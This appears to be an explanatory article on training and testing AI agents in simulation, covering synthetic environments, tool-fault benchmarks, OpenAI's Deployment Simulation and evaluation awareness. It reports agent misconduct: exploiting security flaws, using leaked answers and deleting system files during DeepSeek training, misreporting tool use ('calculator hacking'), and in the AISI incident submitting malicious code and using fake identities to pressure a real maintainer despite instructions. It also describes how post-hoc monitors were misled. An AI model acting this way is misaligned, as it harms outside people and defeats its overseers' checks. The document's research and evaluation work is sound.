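| EnvFactory, 8B | MCP-Atlas | Real services | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| EnvFactory, 8B | τ²-Bench, all three domains | Executable replica, simulated customer | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| GenEnv, 7B | API-Bank | Executable replica | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| GenEnv, 7B | BFCL, long context | Executable replica, one turn at a time | 7.0 | 41.8 |
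| GenEnv, 7B | ALFWorld | Another simulation, one step at a time | 14.2 | 54.5 |

MCP-Atlas gives the clearest evidence of transfer to reality because its tasks run on real tool servers. Training with EnvFactory more than doubled the model's success rate there, but only to about one task in seven. Models trained by two rival methods reached 6.2% and, with EnvScaler, 9.6%. EnvScaler used 191 environments and 11,572 tasks, compared with EnvFactory's 85 environments and 2,575 tasks. But EnvScaler did slightly better than EnvFactory on τ²-Bench and on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, so EnvFactory's smaller set of environments was not better overall.

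BFCL Live takes its tool descriptions and requests from real users, but it checks only whether the model wrote the right call, and no live service has to carry it out, although Castellani and colleagues describe it as a test on real, working APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). The result is therefore evidence that the model can handle real tool descriptions, but not evidence that it can handle a real service that is slow or refuses a request. The gains may also come partly from copying a much larger agent or from learning to format tool calls, because the comparison models had no such training.

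The same caution applies to GenEnv's largest gain, which was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Guo and colleagues split each task into steps and scored them separately, so the result, like that of an open-loop driving test, cannot show whether an agent's early mistakes would prevent it from finishing. On BFCL validation tasks, GenEnv scored 45.8%, while training on 3.3 times as much synthetic data from the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.8%. GenEnv also scored 12.3% higher than a version whose simulator wrote new tasks without adjusting their difficulty. That comparison is better evidence for matching tasks to the agent than the comparison with an untrained model.

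Average scores can hide losses on some tasks. Training raised the score of EnvFactory's eight-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench's airline tasks from 32.0 to 44.0 but lowered its score on the telecom tasks from 21.9 to 13.2. The telecom score dropped during imitation training, and reinforcement learning then recovered a little of the loss. Reinforcement learning without imitation was even less reliable, lowering the same model's τ²-Bench average from 32.3 to 29.1.

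### Synthetic environments at DeepSeek

The academic projects trained models with at most 32 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the same approach on a much larger scale, with a 552-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek kept its training algorithms largely standard and focused on generating tasks and environments. It attributes essentially all the gains made after the initial training on text and images to the scale, variety and checkability of these tasks and environments.

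For office and business tasks, DeepSeek collected records volunteered by employees and outside partners who used the model in their work. It then built imitations of the tools in those records, copying their inputs, outputs and restrictions. When the model failed at a real task, DeepSeek could rebuild the situation and train the model on it repeatedly, much as Waymo turns an incident on the road into a simulated scenario.

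For programming, agents build environments from real code:

1. One agent checks that a project runs in a container, chooses a starting point and designs a task with tests.
2. Another sets up the container and removes anything that would reveal the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads their runs for faulty tests and opportunities to cheat.
4. A repair agent fixes any problems and adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and the task goes through inspection again.

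Training required millions of containers running at once. Agents sometimes exploited newly published security flaws or found leaked answers on servers that supply software packages. Some deleted essential system files, and DeepSeek counted those attempts as failures. DeepSeek also restricted what each container could do and which network connections it could make.

DeepSeek's scores on programming benchmarks kept rising as training continued, including on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks run real programs in containers. This supports the method for work that containers can reproduce. The cause of the gains is less certain, because DeepSeek improved the quantity, variety and checking of its tasks together, and the report does not separate their effects. Scores in containers also do not show how well practice with imitation business tools transfers to the real ones.

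### When a simulator is too uniform

More practice can even make an agent worse with people. *A 20-Point Gap on the Same Model* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which researchers from Stanford and four other universities trained agents to persuade a simulated person to donate money. An agent trained against a single language model learned to exploit that model's habits. Its training reward rose while its success with other simulators fell.

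In 320 sessions with real people, agents trained against one simulator raised an average of $0.46, compared with $0.51 for the untrained model. The difference is small, but training did not help. Late in training, more than 85% of batches contained only identical scores, so GRPO had almost no differences in score to learn from. Updating the simulator along with the agent, and sampling from the simulator's five most recent versions, improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14%.

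An agent can also come to depend on its *scaffold*, the program that gives a language model its tools and passes it their results. The same article reports that an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, solved 20 of 30 tasks with one scaffold and 14 with another. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of the difference. The article suggests that DeepSeek had trained the model with too narrow a set of tools, but this is a guess based on public information. For V4.1, DeepSeek trained one model across several versions of the coding agent Claude Code, and another across OpenCode, Pi and two modes of its own scaffold. Both models continued to improve.

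### Disturbing the tools on purpose

Training across scaffolds is a form of domain randomization. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to individual tools. It first measured how badly common disturbances affect agents. Like *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, it sorted the differences between simulation and reality by the part of the decision process they affect.

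Researchers created 3,522 disturbed versions of 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. They used 22 types of disturbance, each linked to a bug report from a widely used agent program or to a published study. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| What is disturbed | Types | Example | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The user asks about a "gene mutaiton" | Under 5 points |
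| Action | 6 | Another tool has the same name but takes the wrong inputs | Mostly 10–20 points |
| Reward-relevant information | 6 | A tool with "Budget" in its name has a higher listed cost | About 40 points on average |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 points on average |

Misleading tool information lowered o4-mini's score by 33 percentage points, from 71% to 38%. In these tasks, the user asks for the cheapest or fastest option. The most common mistake was to choose a tool because its name sounded efficient, even though its description listed a higher cost.

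For runtime faults, the test program intercepts the model's first call and returns an error message. The model then has one more turn. It gets full credit for making the correct call and none for giving up or making a wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably close the gap. For example, runtime faults lowered accuracy by 38 points for Qwen3-32B but only 29 for Qwen3-8B. However, the larger model started from a higher score, and both models made the right call on about 38% of tasks after a fault. A small drop can also reflect a low starting score. Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop, 17 points, but made the right call on only 34% of tasks after a fault.

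### Training on disturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues based their training on ToolRL, a published method that applies GRPO to about 4,000 tool-calling examples. They kept its code and settings but replaced the examples with disturbed ones. Their version, ToolRL-DR, covers the 16 types of disturbance that affect observations, actions and reward-relevant information. They left out runtime faults because these appear only when an agent makes a call, so they could not add them to a fixed set of examples.

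The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. The first three columns give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the drop in accuracy caused by runtime faults, in percentage points.

| Training | Undisturbed | Misleading tool information | Runtime faults | Runtime gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Imitation on clean examples | 59.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 57.7 |
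| ToolRL on clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| ToolRL-DR on disturbed examples | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 23.1 |

Compared with ToolRL, the new training shrank the runtime gap by 8.4 points, or about 27%, without reducing accuracy on undisturbed tasks. No developer can list every fault that a live service might produce, but if practice with confusing tools also helps with timeouts, a training environment does not have to include every fault.

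Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater persistence, and the failure counts fit that explanation. Across the six kinds of runtime fault, ToolRL failed 808 times, and in about 380 of those it stopped calling tools, often telling the user to try again later. ToolRL-DR did this about 240 times. Wrong calls rose only from 428 to about 462, so many of the attempts that ToolRL abandoned became successful retries with ToolRL-DR.

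The model trained to imitate clean examples responded correctly after only 2% of faults. It did nearly as well as the others on undisturbed tasks, so a developer who tested it only under clean conditions would not have discovered this weakness.

### How far the 27% can be trusted

The choice of baseline makes the improvement look larger. The original model had a runtime gap of 23.7 points before any of this training, almost the same as ToolRL-DR's 23.1. Training on clean examples had widened the gap, and training on disturbed ones avoided this. After a fault, ToolRL-DR answered correctly about four points more often than the original model, but it was also about four points better on undisturbed tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that clean training can make an agent fragile than that randomization makes it unusually robust.

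A cleaner test of transfer measured accuracy when models were given misleading tool information. A model trained only on disturbed observations and actions scored 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for ToolRL. Including examples of misleading information in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%.

The scoring also rewards retrying a failed call, whether or not that is sensible. A model gets full credit for repeating its call even when the error is that its credentials are invalid or have expired. With a live refund service, repeating the call would not fix the credentials, and after a timeout it might pay the customer twice. Each task in the benchmark ends before such consequences could appear.

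All 199 tasks involve a single turn, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations in which mistakes accumulate or a user can clarify what she wants. With so few tasks, each score on undisturbed tasks has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. ToolRL-DR's advantage over ToolRL under runtime faults is statistically significant, but it was measured on only one small model. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026.

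The "real" side of this sim-to-real comparison is also simulated. A bug report shows that a fault happened at least once, but not how often it happens. The benchmark applies each disturbance to every task it suits, so a 30-point fall does not mean that an agent would do 30 points worse in use. If 2% of calls failed in a live service, and each failure had the measured effect, the agent's average score on tasks with one call would fall by about 0.6 points.

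Some of the original bugs also differ from what the benchmark tests. In one report, an agent waited forever for a reply because its software set no time limit, so it never had a chance to retry. In the benchmark, the agent receives a message that the call has timed out.

Randomization has had harder tests in driving, such as Osiński and colleagues' drives in real traffic. A driving developer can also measure a car's steering and randomize it within a range around the measured value. Similarly, the developer of a refund agent could log how often each tool times out, rejects a login or changes its inputs, and use the log to set how often each fault occurs in training.

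ToolRL-DR learned to be persistent, much as a driving policy trained on too wide a range of steering responses learns to be cautious. Caution can help with an unforeseen delay but is otherwise a drawback. Persistence similarly helps when a failed call is safe to repeat. To learn when a refund is not safe to repeat, an agent needs an environment in which a call can time out after the money has been sent, and a reward that penalises paying twice.

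## Testing software agents before release

After training a refund agent, a developer has to decide whether to let it handle real customers' money. In *From Self-driving to Autonomous Voice Agents*, Brooke Hopkins (2025) argues for making that decision the way developers of self-driving cars do. Hopkins led Waymo's evaluation infrastructure team, then founded Coval, which sells testing for agents that talk with customers, so she has a commercial interest in the argument. Her talk supports it with examples rather than measurements.

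### What Hopkins takes from driving

According to Hopkins, developers of self-driving cars first drove the cars around and noted what went wrong. Then they scripted scenarios with an exact expected response. These tests were repeatable, but they were expensive to maintain and soon went out of date. Later, developers ran many varied simulations and counted how often each type of event occurred. Hopkins recommends the last approach for software agents, using simulated customers who can respond to whatever the agent says, because in a conversation, as in traffic, each action affects what happens next.

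A developer who counts events also does not need a reference answer for every message. For any conversation, the developer can check whether the agent resolved the request, repeated itself or said something forbidden. A language model can do this for many conversations, but Hopkins wants people to label some first, so that the developer can adjust the model until its judgments match their labels.

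When a run fails, Hopkins advises repeating the scenario, 100 times in her example, to find out whether the failure is typical or rare. After a repair, the developer runs a *regression set*, a collection of scenarios that the agent should still handle correctly. Hopkins imagines a car that ignores a stop sign. A software change fixes this but might also make the car stop every ten seconds, which a test of that one junction would not reveal. The developer runs larger tests before release, and afterwards monitors real conversations and turns new failures into new scenarios.

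Hopkins also recommends using only as much realism as each test needs. Typed messages are enough to test whether an agent calls the right tools. Testing how it handles interruptions requires a simple synthetic voice, and testing it on accents or background noise requires realistic audio, which costs more. Developers of self-driving cars make the same choice when they test a planner on lists of road users instead of camera images. But it is not always obvious which details matter, as the overly cooperative customers in τ-bench showed.

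### What 100 runs establish

Suppose the refund agent completes all 100 runs of a scenario without a failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If it fails once, the highest plausible rate *p* is the one that would give at most one failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100·p·(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7%, so the two results are hard to tell apart. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 runs and the same chance of exactly one. A developer who saw one failure, changed something irrelevant and repeated the test would therefore see no failures more than a third of the time, and might believe the change had worked.

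A single failure proves that the agent can fail in the simulated scenario. But if the developer chose the scenario because of that failure, the failure should not count towards the estimated failure rate. Even a precise rate applies only to that scenario. As in driving, the developer also needs to know how often the situation arises in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier agent already in use can take those frequencies from its records. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method of this kind called Deployment Simulation. It resembles log replay, with a new language model in place of the new driving software. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

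1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real one.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for the new model.
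5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

In log replay, the recorded people cannot react to the system being tested. Deployment Simulation mostly avoids this problem because it stops after one reply, before the user would have to respond, but this also means it cannot show a mistake growing over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of misbehaviour rates. That result doesn't show that a single reply is enough to test whether an agent can complete a refund that takes many exchanges.

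The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. The study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about having used a tool.

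### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the method could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories.

Over three releases, those nine categories had 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation predicted 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts predicted 16, so the advantage was mostly in the large changes.

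Difficult prompts can mislead testers about whether a new model will be safer in real use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real use such answers fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A driving test full of dangerous cut-ins can mislead in the same way if nobody corrects for how rare they are. In three of the other cases, all about extremism, the challenging prompts didn't show whether unsafe answers would become more or less common, because no model had given an unsafe answer to any of them.

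The method did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score overall was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, so repeating the old figure worked well. Deployment Simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the other nine.

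OpenAI reasonably considers large changes the most important to predict. But a developer learns only after release which categories changed a lot, so the developer cannot use the win rate for those categories to judge beforehand how much to trust a particular forecast. A forecast of a large increase could be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. Deployment Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been much more accurate.

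Calculator hacking is also the only new problem the method has discovered. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automatic search found it when they later simulated that release. If OpenAI had run the search before release, it would have caught the problem. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it.

Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results. They registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026 and a revised set in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the data. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made their method look worse.

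### Why the worst forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The rates below are invented to show the calculation.

| Replies by GPT-5.4 | Cases per 100,000 |
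|---|---|
| Simulated, in conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 (the forecast) | 2 |
| Simulated, in conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Real | 30 |

The first two rows share an environment, so the factor of 1.5 between them comes from the change in traffic. The last two rows involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the tenfold difference between them comes from the environment. The full error is the product of the two, a factor of 15. In other cases, one error can raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so that they partly cancel.

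In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, a difference they have since removed.

This is fairly good news for developers, who can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. They can also measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real record. They have no similar check for changes in traffic. The forecasts covered successive models in one series, and a new tool or a major product change could alter users' requests much more. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between successive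 models, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

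### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A chat model may need no tools for its next reply, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. It reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, all of which may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore used a language model to write the tools' replies, as Simia does for training. It tested this on about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with coding agents, replacing GPT-5.4 with the then unreleased GPT-5.5. The simulator, itself based on GPT-5.4, had four aids:

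- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary fault.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy in a container and report what happens.
- **Past tool replies.** A searchable collection from other conversations shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look up current information but cannot change anything.

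For a refund agent, the equivalents would be the old conversation, a copy of the shop's software and database from that day, past replies from the payment company, and permission to look up a payment without making one.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another model, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated ending to the same conversation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids. When the simulator had all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

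That result is weaker than it looks, because a convincing reply can still be wrong. In *EnvSimBench*, simulators often wrote the right message while recording the wrong change to the data. The judge and the simulator also used the same underlying model, so they might miss the same errors. A better check is whether the agent misbehaves as often in simulation as in real use. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work, its misbehaviour rates were just about within the margin of error of those in the real records.

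The original run also becomes less useful as the new agent departs from it, just as a reconstructed street becomes less accurate when a simulated car leaves the recorded path. If the old agent refunded a water bottle and the new one tries to exchange it, the record contains no reply to copy, so the simulator has to rely on its other aids or make one up.

### Failures too rare to appear

Replaying more conversations reveals rarer failures, but only up to a point. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the probability that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

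1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A test of this size would therefore miss the failure about nine times out of ten, although a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations, and the automatic search would then have to detect a single case among them.

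OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. For rarer dangers, it still relies on targeted tests and on people who try to make the model misbehave. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correct for the distortion this causes, as driving researchers do with importance sampling. Replaying old conversations would still miss a failure that only a new tool makes possible if nothing in them leads the agent to use the tool in that way.

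### When the agent recognises the test

A language model can infer from the wording of a task that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would in use. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for either the ability to recognize a test or a model's statement that it is in one. A driving network may also respond differently to rendered and real images, but it doesn't reason about who is showing them to it or why.

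Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Two monitors searched the original model's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and the other looked for any reasoning about how people might oversee or grade it.

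| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The other standard tests, which covered mathematics, research questions and coding, had detection rates between 98.9% and 99.9%. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", seem to have revealed most of them as tests. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test whose runs the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use.

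A detection rate of 100% does not prove that a model behaved differently because of the test. The classifier was asked directly, after the work was finished, and the model doing the work may never have considered whether it was being tested. In the reward-hacking tests, only 1.2% of its reasoning mentioned an alignment test. Recognising a coding exercise may also not change how a model writes the code. Alignment tests provide some evidence of an effect, because monitors judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions far more often there than in simulated use. But monitors can judge only the reasoning a model writes down.

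The low rates for replayed chats also don't prove that a model will behave in them as it does in real use. Deployment Simulation underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold even though it started from real users' messages. In addition, the comparison in the table used GPT-5.2 replayed on its own conversations. A new model tested before release has to continue conversations that contain an older model's replies, which might be unfamiliar to it.

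### A test that reached real people

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well seven models could solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse in order to measure the models' full abilities.

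In ten of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

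The connection was already open, so the agents did not break out of their container. Some runs also had a faulty task description that made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its intended limits. The faulty description cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because they acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

Simulated practice is safe only if the simulator is separate from the real world. A simulated car cannot drive onto a real street, but a software agent uses the same kinds of commands in a test as in real work, and one open connection or working password can let those commands affect real systems. A shop that left its live payment credentials in a test container would face a similar risk. AISI noticed the problem only when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems. It is now restricting internet access and building monitors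 that can block an agent's actions during a test, so the live monitoring that Hopkins recommends after release is also needed before release.

### Replaying the incident

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had acted this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. This time, a language model without internet access simulated all the tools. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

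With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it continued working without being asked, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued despite saying, when asked, that this would harm real people.

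A question-based test would have given a misleadingly good result here, as an open-loop test can for a driving planner. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, the model took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use such assistants.

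To see whether the problem was more widespread, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for the other four, which included Anthropic's newer Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Evaluation awareness makes both the high and the low figures hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models may have improved, or they may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real.

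Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing an attack just because the model correctly said that its target was simulated, since Mythos 5 wrongly said this about a real person. They also cite an OpenAI finding that models mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal work. Anthropic draws more cautious conclusions from such results. It investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems from security tests that were supposed to be offline, and rebuilt one of them as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic does not know how far their 30% rate applies to the real world.

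Anthropic's usual audits before release had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this severe, partly because they had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic has since added one. A monitor that reviewed the agent's reasoning afterwards would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, they reliably caught the same behaviour.
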